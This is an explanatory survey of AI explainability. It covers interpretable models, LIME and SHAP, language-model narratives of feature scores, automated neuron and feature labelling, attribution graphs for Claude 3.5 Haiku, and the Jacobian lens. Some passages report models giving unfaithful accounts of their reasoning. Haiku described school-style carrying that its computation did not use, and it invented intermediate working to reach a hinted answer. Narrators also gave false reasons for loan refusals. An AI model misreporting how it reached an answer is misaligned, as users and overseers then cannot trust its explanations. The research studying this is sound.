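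Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can read. A few if-then rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If 1% of those entries are mistyped, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake. A judge could also see that the rules leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

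Ribeiro and colleagues had already acknowledged that no explanation can be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and they aimed only for a stand-in that matches the model near the input being explained. LIME can also report how well the stand-in matches the model on the altered copies of that input, which gives the reader some warning when the fit is poor.

SHAP's local accuracy rules out any error at the input itself, but not at other inputs. In the lung example, SHAP's stand-in is 0.2 + 0.45 × smoking + 0.25 × asbestos. This is exact for the full note, but it gives 0.65 for smoking alone, where the model gives 0.5. Local accuracy alone would even allow a score of zero for smoking and 0.7 for asbestos. Rudin's complaint therefore still applies, because matching the output doesn't establish the reasons for it.

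Rudin's conclusion is harder to accept for debugging. An engineer who learns from LIME that a classifier relies on "Posting" can delete the word and see whether the prediction changes. She only needs leads that are right reasonably often, so a tool that is wrong one time in ten could still save her a lot of work. Rudin's argument is strongest for a defendant who gets a single explanation and can't run the model to test it.

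The bigger difficulty is that readable models don't exist for every task. Rudin's evidence holds up well for structured data, where it mostly comes from, meaning tables with clearly defined columns. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, had AI coding agents invent new readable models and compared them on 65 such datasets. One was nearly as accurate as TabPFN, the most accurate standard model they tried (an average rank of 0.19 against 0.16, where zero is best). It also passed 71% of the readability tests, compared with 17% for TabPFN. However, GPT-4o judged readability, so these models may be easier for a language model to follow than for a person. All the tasks also involved predicting a number from a table. No set of rules that a person could read comes near a large language model at writing or answering questions, so any explanation available for those tasks will be imperfect.

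### Language models that turn scores into prose

Even when a model's input is a table of facts, a score such as +0.135 means little to someone whose loan application has just been rejected. Researchers now pass the scores to a language model and have it write the explanation. The explanation can be wrong because the scores misrepresent the target model or because the prose misrepresents the scores. These researchers generally measure only the second kind of error and call an explanation faithful if it matches the scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) states that this assumes the scores are right.

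Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed automatic measures for the comparison. A language model extracts what the narrative claims about each fact's value, sign (whether it helped or hurt) and rank in importance. A short program then checks these claims against the table of scores. Using a program for the check makes sense because language models are worse at checking numbers than at judging general quality, according to work cited in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026).

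He and Martens give an example of a narrative about a student's chance of passing a course. It misstates the student's figure for going out, says weekend drinking helped when it hurt, and swaps the order of two factors. Of 100 narratives by a DeepSeek model, 31 contained at least one such error. They then had language models check and rewrite the narratives. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing both, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30, by its own count, to 3. The checkers sometimes marked accurate narratives as wrong, and a majority vote among five models made this less common. When another model suggested smoother wording, the narratives ranked the factors less accurately on four of the five datasets.

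Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied explanations of bad news, such as a refused loan. Five language models each wrote about 400 cases, using the three highest-scoring facts in each. The figures give the share of claims that matched the scores:

| Narrator | Value | Sign | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
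| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The sign matters most to an applicant, who may try to change whatever counted against them. In 86% of the sign errors, the narrator said that a fact that had helped the applicant was a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The two smallest models made this error with more than half of the helpful facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%. In one dataset about employees, having one to five years of experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, explaining that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so women got the wrong explanation more often.

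In a third of the student cases, all three top facts pointed towards passing. The model assigned remedial classes to anyone with a predicted risk of failure above 10%, so an honest narrator would presumably have said that the student was doing fairly well and the threshold was low. Two of the narrators instead told students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past.

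Some of the added causes were not in the scores. The prompt specified that the model had not used the students' health, but GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 27.9% of its narratives about students in poor health. In nearly half of those mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome.

A narrative can score well and still misrepresent the model. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports that its narratives covered facts carrying 94.2% of the total importance and were rated well above the raw scores on human-aligned criteria. But coverage only measures whether a narrative mentions a fact, so a narrative with full coverage can still get the direction of every fact's effect wrong.

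Checks on value, sign and rank would catch that, but they can't test the reasons a narrative gives. One narrative in He and Martens's study says that a student's past failures reduced the chance of passing, because many failures indicate low engagement. The checker can confirm the number of failures, the direction of their effect and their rank. It can't check the claim about engagement, the part that sounds most like an explanation, because the table of scores contains nothing to compare it with.

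## Language models that label neurons and features

A label for one part of a network is easier to check than a narrative about importance scores. If a language model writes that a neuron responds to films, a researcher can run the target model on texts about films and see whether the neuron activates. Researchers used to label neurons by hand, which isn't practical for a model with hundreds of thousands of them.

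### Label, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that was already old at the time. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts of text and kept the 20 that made a given neuron most active. GPT-4 read those excerpts, along with the neuron's activity at each token, and wrote a short label. One label, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

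GPT-4 then received only the label and some test text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. This step is called simulation. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted activity and the true activity. For illustration, suppose the text is "The actor played Hamlet again" and each word is one token:

| | The | actor | played | Hamlet | again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
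| True activity | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted activity | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. Subtracting the average leaves −2, 0, −2, 6, −2 for the true activity and −2, 2, −2, 4, −2 for the prediction. Multiplying the two rows place by place and adding up gives 36. The squares add up to 48 in the true row and 32 in the predicted row, so

score = 36 ÷ √(48 × 32) ≈ 0.92

A score of 1 means the prediction rises and falls exactly in proportion to the true activity, and 0 means there is no such relationship. The score doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, so a simulator that predicted 40 for "actor" and 60 for "Hamlet" would also get 0.92.

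Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, even though the test texts included some of those that activated each neuron most. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Scores rose slowly as the explainers became more capable, but fell sharply as the models being explained grew larger. This was discouraging because large models most need explaining.

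A more demanding score measures the effect on the target model's output. The experimenter replaces the neuron's true activity with the simulated activity while the model runs, and compares the damage with what happens when the neuron stays fixed at its average:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activity ÷ change in output with average activity)

If fixing the neuron at its average changes the output by 0.10 and using the simulated activity changes it by 0.04, the score is 0.6. This score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

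### Labels that are too broad

A correlation score can reveal a label's mistake only if the test texts include a case where the label leads to a wrong prediction. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". On the text "The bridge opened in 2000", the neuron's true activity might be 0, 0, 0, 0, 8. A simulator that follows the label could predict exactly that and score a perfect 1. If the test also includes "The bridge closed in 2001", the neuron stays inactive but the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 again, and the score over all ten tokens drops to 0.67.

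The second text will probably never come up. The score came from ten excerpts, of which five were those that excited the neuron most and five were random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

In about 199 cases out of 200, then, the label keeps its perfect score although it is wrong about half the years it covers.

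The problem also arose in practice. The list of contributions in Bills and colleagues credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the labels were overly broad. EleutherAI, a research group, uses a similar case to show that labels can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" also covers bus stops, while "'stop' after 'don't'" misses "won't stop".

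Huang and colleagues tested for both errors in 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the sentences activated the neuron. To look for false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label fitted them. They also checked the test sentences by hand and removed faulty ones.

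On average, only 64% of the strings that fitted a label activated the neuron, and a label covered only 50% of the strings that activated its neuron. These figures give an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of about 0.56. Labels assigned at random scored zero, so GPT-4's labels contained real information, but they were still a poor guide to what the neurons did. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for Wednesday but not for Thursday, and also for a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

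Huang and colleagues counted any activity above zero, which is a strict standard for labels written to describe a neuron's strongest responses. But they also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a label's original score and its F1 score, perhaps partly because all 300 labels came from the top of the original score's range. Even so, the original score couldn't have helped someone pick out the accurate labels among those 300.

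Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers as their labels implied. For example, if a group of neurons carries the year, copying its activity from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" into the prompt "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran similar tests on numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, using neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels. Except on numbers, these neurons had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the relevant words in the test inputs did much better, so the model had useful neurons that choosing by label had missed.

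The problem lies partly in the neurons themselves, though. Huang and colleagues never found a task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. Even in the first layer, where the effects were most concentrated, it took about 20% of the neurons to account for 80% of the effect.

Labels can also be vague. More than 30% of Bills and colleagues' labels contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could mean toppings, Italian dishes or fast food, and each reading predicts different activity. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for explanations because its expressions have exact meanings, but fewer people could read the explanations.

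### Moving from neurons to features

If one neuron responds to several unrelated things, no short label will fit it. Bills and colleagues therefore also searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could label well. They labelled a random direction, adjusted it to raise its score, relabelled it and repeated. In layer 10, the directions they found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. Some of the increase was to be expected because the search optimised that score, but the result still suggested that there were better things to label than neurons.

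Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find many such directions at once. This leaves more to label, because one SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features and researchers may train one for every layer. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of a small GPT-2 model would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and about $1,300 with its own.

Most of the saving comes from replacing simulation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, reasoned that an SAE feature is inactive almost all the time, so a good label should mainly help someone tell when the feature is active at all. In their detection test, a language model reads the label and a mix of excerpts, then picks out the ones that activate the feature. In fuzzing, each excerpt has certain words marked, and the language model judges whether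 the feature is active on those words. For the "stop" feature, the mark is correct in "Please don't **stop** singing" but not in "Please don't stop **singing**".

The two tests catch different mistakes. The label "the word 'stop'" would do well at fuzzing, since it identifies the right word in any sentence where the feature is active. It could do worse at detection if some of the other sentences mention bus stops. Paulo and colleagues also tried a much cheaper test, embedding, in which a small model converts the label and the excerpts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. They compared the scores with human ratings of how well 81 labels described the texts that activated their features:

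| Test | Cost of scoring 100,000 labels | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

The costs in the first three rows assume that the language model Llama 70B does the scoring. The human raters saw the label next to individual texts, so they may have given broad labels high scores as readily as the machine scorers did.

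By these measures, SAE features got much better labels than neurons. Some labels were specific and accurate. The label "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", for a feature in layer 5, scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another label, in layer 0, covered nouns referring to "people, places, ideas, or concepts", which includes most nouns. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing on detection.

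The choice of examples given to the explainer also affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the texts that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were concise and specific but failed on texts that activated the feature less. When they drew examples from the whole range, the labels covered more of those texts but could become too vague. An evaluation that uses only the strongest examples would miss this trade-off. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and both resembled a person's labels. This suggests that the explainer's ability was not the only limit on the scores, though current models would presumably write better labels.

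Detection doesn't fully solve the problem of labels that are too broad, because its inactive excerpts are random too, and random text rarely contains a near miss such as "bus stop". Near misses matter more as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. EleutherAI has experimented with taking counterexamples from texts that activate similar features. It has also had a language model write new sentences from the label to test whether they activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the sentences did. EleutherAI couldn't tell how often this was due to the label and how often it was due to the model that wrote the sentences.

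Researchers can get around this uncertainty by testing labellers on cases where they already know the correct label. In an experiment described by Atkinson and Feucht, Chandan Singh and colleagues built functions that measured how closely a text matched a known phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". Their labeller recovered the right description 88% of the time, and about 67% of the time when they restricted its texts or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht point out that the texts came from the same dataset as the descriptions, which may have inflated the result. Each function also measured a single idea that somebody had already put into words, which may not be true of a real feature.

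### Models trained to write labels

Researchers can also use scores to train better labellers. Transluce, a research organisation, had a language model write several labels for each neuron and kept the one that scored best in simulation. Transluce then trained a model with only 8 billion weights on these labels, and this model wrote better labels than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that Transluce had selected this way with labels from other methods. For each label, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. A label passed if the neuron was more active, on average, on the first five. Transluce's labels did better on this test than those from any other method. The test is lenient, since a label can pass while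 being wrong about several of the sentences. If simulation scores let broad labels through, a labeller trained on those scores could learn to write broad labels.

A model can also learn to label its own features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that language models needed only a small amount of training to describe their own features. They clearly outperformed methods that use a model without this training, and also did better than borrowing the label of the most similar SAE feature. A target model explained itself better than other models explained it, even when those models were larger. One plausible reason is that a copy of the target already uses the same directions, so it has less to learn about what they mean.

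### What a feature does to the output

The labels discussed so far describe what makes a neuron or feature active, but not what that activity then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops, which might make the model capitalize the next word or help it count sentences. The label "active at full stops" would be accurate in either case.

Sometimes the texts that activate a feature have no recognisable pattern. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have nothing simple in common. EleutherAI describes another that is active on a jumble of prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The explainer could make little sense of them until it was also given the words the feature promotes, such as "her", "she" and "herself". The feature makes feminine pronouns more likely and is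 active where one might come next. To label it from the input alone, the explainer would have to work out when the target model predicts such a pronoun.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways to label features by their effects. Their simpler method, VocabProj, uses the table that converts a model's final activation into a score for each token. Multiplying the feature's direction by this table shows which tokens the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. In the earlier toy model with three numbers, the direction for "France" was (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the table holds (1, 1, 0) for "Paris", (−1, 1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 0, 1) for "bread". Ignoring a rescaling step, the scores are

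Paris: 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4
Rome: −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2
bread: 0

An explainer then reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. This takes almost no computing power but ignores everything later layers do to the activation, which is probably why it works worse for features in early layers.

The other method, TokenChange, runs those later layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed a feature at a high value while the model processed 32 random passages and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

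Researchers tested whether a label described a feature's effects by steering the target model. They gave the model openings such as "I think" and amplified the feature while it continued the text, then did the same with two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini was given the label and all three sets of continuations and was asked to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers kept the interventions similar in strength, because a very strong one can make almost any model repeat itself.

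Labels from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels from output tokens did better on the steering test, often by a wide margin. Transluce's labels followed the same pattern, so selecting them by simulation score hadn't solved the problem. Combining all three sources generally gave the best results on both tests, but scores on the steering test still reached only about 66% for features in the running activation between layers and 45% to 50% for features in the MLP steps. GPT-4o mini had written most of the labels it was judging, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues did compare its judgments with human evaluations. They describe the steering test as fairly noisy.

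They then read the labels for 100 features, counting only labels that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases, the input and output labels were similar. In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature was active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promoted words about war. Together, its labels suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither label suggests alone. In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relationship.

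Output labels can even help with features that appear to do nothing. In some of the SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model, up to 29% of features were "dead", meaning that no text in the dataset had activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts using the tokens that such features promoted or suppressed. Of the dead features they tested, these prompts activated 62% of those in the running activation but only 9% of those in the MLP steps. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and a single token. Many of the features had therefore seemed dead only because the dataset lacked text that would activate them.

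A label made from output tokens also can't easily describe a feature that tracks position in a text, because no particular word stands for "near the beginning". Nor does it show when a feature matters. A graph that traces an answer through labelled features needs descriptions of both what activates each feature and what the feature does, since each one has to be connected to earlier and later steps.

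Paulo and colleagues turned the steering test into a score by measuring how much easier a label becomes to guess once a language model has read the steered text:

intervention score = average log-probability of the label after steered text − average log-probability of the label after ordinary text

In the layer studied, features with poor fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better intervention scores. A low score on an input test therefore doesn't always mean that a feature is meaningless. The feature may be easier to explain by its effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate it.

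A feature can also affect the output as expected but matter very little. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". An SAE trained on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, contained features that were far more active for one name than for others. A label such as "Mary is the answer" would have seemed well supported. Switching off one of these features reduced the model's preference for its name by 0.7 points, compared with an average lead of about 3.7 for the correct name. But the model still got 98% of the prompts right with fifteen such features switched off at once.

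The most selective features also tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. That correlation is uncertain because it covers so few features, and Munigety's paper is a single-author preprint about one small model and one narrow task. If the pattern holds more widely, the features that are easiest to label would often be among the less important ones, which would be a problem for anyone who relies on clean labels.

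Munigety then changed the prompts, using unfamiliar words, new names and different sentence structures. The features' firing patterns could stay the same while their effect on the answer fell substantially. Someone who checked the labels only against the texts that activate the features would have missed this drop.

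## Tracing how a model reached one answer

Even an accurate label doesn't show whether a feature contributed to a particular answer, as with "France" in the Lyon example. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for finding out. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that are active on one prompt and how strongly each one influences later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

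Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which closely resembles the Lyon one. Haiku answered "Austin", and they wanted to know whether it had first worked out "Texas".

### Building and testing a graph

The method starts by replacing the MLP steps, whose neurons are hard to read, with features. An SAE can't do this, because it only rebuilds an activation that already exists. Ameisen and colleagues use a related network, a cross-layer transcoder, which takes the activation entering an MLP step and predicts what that step will add. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

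feature strengths at layer k = threshold(encoder for layer k × activation at layer k)

predicted MLP output at layer k = sum over layers j up to k of (decoder from j to k × feature strengths at j)

The threshold sets weak responses to zero. Training penalises prediction errors and, as with an SAE, the use of many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at any one token.

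When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP step in a small 18-layer test model with the transcoder's predictions, the result chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's rescaling factors and its attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

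With those parts fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

contribution = activity of the first feature × weight connecting it to the second

The contributions add up to the second feature's total input. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives these inputs (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Activity × weight | Contribution | Share of input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
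| "Texas" | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| "say a capital" | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Error node | | 0.8 | 20% |

If "Texas" supplies half of the input to this "say Austin" feature, which supplies half of the input to the final score for "Austin", and "Texas" also supplies 10% of that score's input directly, its total influence is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.35. Software adds up every path through the graph in this way by computing A + A² + A³ + …, where A is the table of all the shares, A² covers paths with two steps, and so on. It then prunes the nodes and connections with little influence. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

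Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers simplify it further by hand. They label each feature from the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and its neighbours in the graph. Then they group features that have the same role. For example, three features might respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but researchers can group them if the model is writing an acronym, because the only relevant role of each is to signal a "D".

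The finished diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by steering that model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but suppressing the "capital" features left them largely unchanged. When they replaced "Texas" with "California", Haiku answered "Sacramento". So Haiku does work out the state, but the diagram also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". Haiku seems to use the two-step route and the shortcut at the same time.

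Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before running these tests, which makes the results more convincing, but the tests are coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, sometimes by much more than the features' normal activity, and typically used the layer where the change had the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed. The tests therefore support the broad outline of a graph better than its individual connections.

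### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because researchers can check a feature on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. For "36+59=", the graph shows two main paths running side by side. (A further path of medium precision also contributes.)

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to one for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

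The feature for the pair of digits acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs something like it because a single feature can't recognise every sum that makes 5 directly from the two numbers. That feature would have to respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Its input is one amount from the first number plus another from the second, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the feature's threshold for responding, the input for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must be as well. The model therefore has to recognise particular pairs first and combine them afterwards.

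Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The same digit-pair feature also works outside arithmetic. It was active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

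The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the method it described.

The better evidence against Haiku's account is that suppressing the last-digit features left the "near 92" features mostly intact. In the school method, the tens depend on the carry, so suppressing the last digits should also have disrupted the model's estimate of the answer's size. The altered answers alone wouldn't disprove the account, since carrying also gives 98 if the 36 becomes a 39. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Haiku's explanation was plausible and would give the right answer if followed,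 but it wasn't faithful to how the model computed the sum.

A graph can also help show whether a model that followed a hint reached its answer through the argument it wrote. Hint experiments can't settle this. In one such case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku worked backwards from the suggested answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, so in that response, at least, the written working was not the source of the answer.

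### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The planned word also affected the words leading up to it, such as "like".

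At the line break in 25 other poems, the researchers added features for a new end word, and Haiku ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or Haiku may not have planned one.

### What a graph leaves out, and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

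Error nodes are one reason tracing can fail. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling and random capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph showed features for refusal but no way to trace where they came from.

A graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature for text following "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues say that graphs are essentially useless in many cases like this one.

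Graphs also show only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature staying inactive. In Haiku, features for "can't answer the question" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to look for the suppressed "can't answer" features, which are missing from the graph.

The replacement model can also use different steps from the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, these were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means that two changes point in the same direction). The differences grew considerably over the following layers, so a long chain of steps in a graph is less trustworthy than a short one.

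Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that makes it easy to draw graphs for popular open-weight models. But Anthropic estimated the same year that a person needs a few hours to understand a graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. It suggested that AI might help extend the method to the thousands of words in a long chain of thought.

Language models can already label features, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable, and none of the automatic methods they tried for grouping features worked well enough. People also mislabel features. Before plotting the addition features on all 10,000 sums, the researchers thought the feature for 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. A language model summarising a graph with that label would leave out the digit-pair step, and its summary would still read well. By 2026, Barez and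 colleagues counted automated interpretability among the field's six main research orientations, but also proposed guardrails for it and ways to combine it with human analysis.

### Turning one activation into words

A lens is much quicker to use than a graph because it turns a single activation directly into a ranked list of words. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the table that the model normally applies after its last layer. VocabProj does the same with a feature's direction. Like VocabProj, the logit lens is weak in early layers. *U-Space* (2026) points out that this is because it treats all the remaining layers as if they did nothing.

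In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates what the remaining layers do. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in an output would change if each number in an input changed very slightly. Here the input is the activation at a middle layer, and the outputs are the final-layer activations at the same position and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

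J = average of (change in a final activation ÷ small change in the middle activation)

word scores = output table × J × middle activation

(A rescaling step comes before the output table.) Suppose a middle activation is (0, 0, 2), and the output table is the earlier toy one, with (1, 1, 0) for "Paris", (−1, 1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 0, 1) for "bread". The logit lens gives "bread" a score of 2 and the cities zero. But suppose the later layers, on average, turn each unit in the third place into (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction for "France". Then J turns the activation into (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the scores become

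Paris: 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8
Rome: −1.2 + 1.6 = 0.4
bread: 0

A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix what an activation generally leads the model to say with how the model uses it in that prompt. Averaging across prompts is meant to keep only the general part. The averaged Jacobian is fixed, so it can only approximate layers whose effects vary with the input. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives how far this approximation makes the J-lens differ from the best possible readout of its kind.

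Another method, the tuned lens, trains a table for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early, so it is less useful for finding the steps in between.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude models the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, they measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

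They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping intermediate concepts, such as the animals, took effect at an earlier depth than swapping answers, such as the numbers, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

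Swaps worked less well when the same swap had to change the answers to several different questions. Gurnee and colleagues asked several questions about each of a set of countries, months, animals and number words, and made the same swap whatever the question. For instance, replacing France with China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Only 76 of 192 swaps made the expected answer the model's first choice, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present, as number words usually were.

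The J-lens can also show the order in which results appear. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", it showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers of Opus 4.5. But it doesn't show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. A lens applied to 36 + 59 might show "95" without showing the two paths.

The J-lens has other limits. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the token the model is about to write. It can only show concepts that are single tokens, so "black hole" may appear as "black".

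*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) addresses this last problem by having the target model help read its own activations. The model receives the prompt and a fragment such as "black", and generates complete concepts that begin with it. A second step converts each concept into a direction and measures how well that direction matches the original activation. This check is needed because the model might produce "black hole" from the prompt alone, which would be text inversion.

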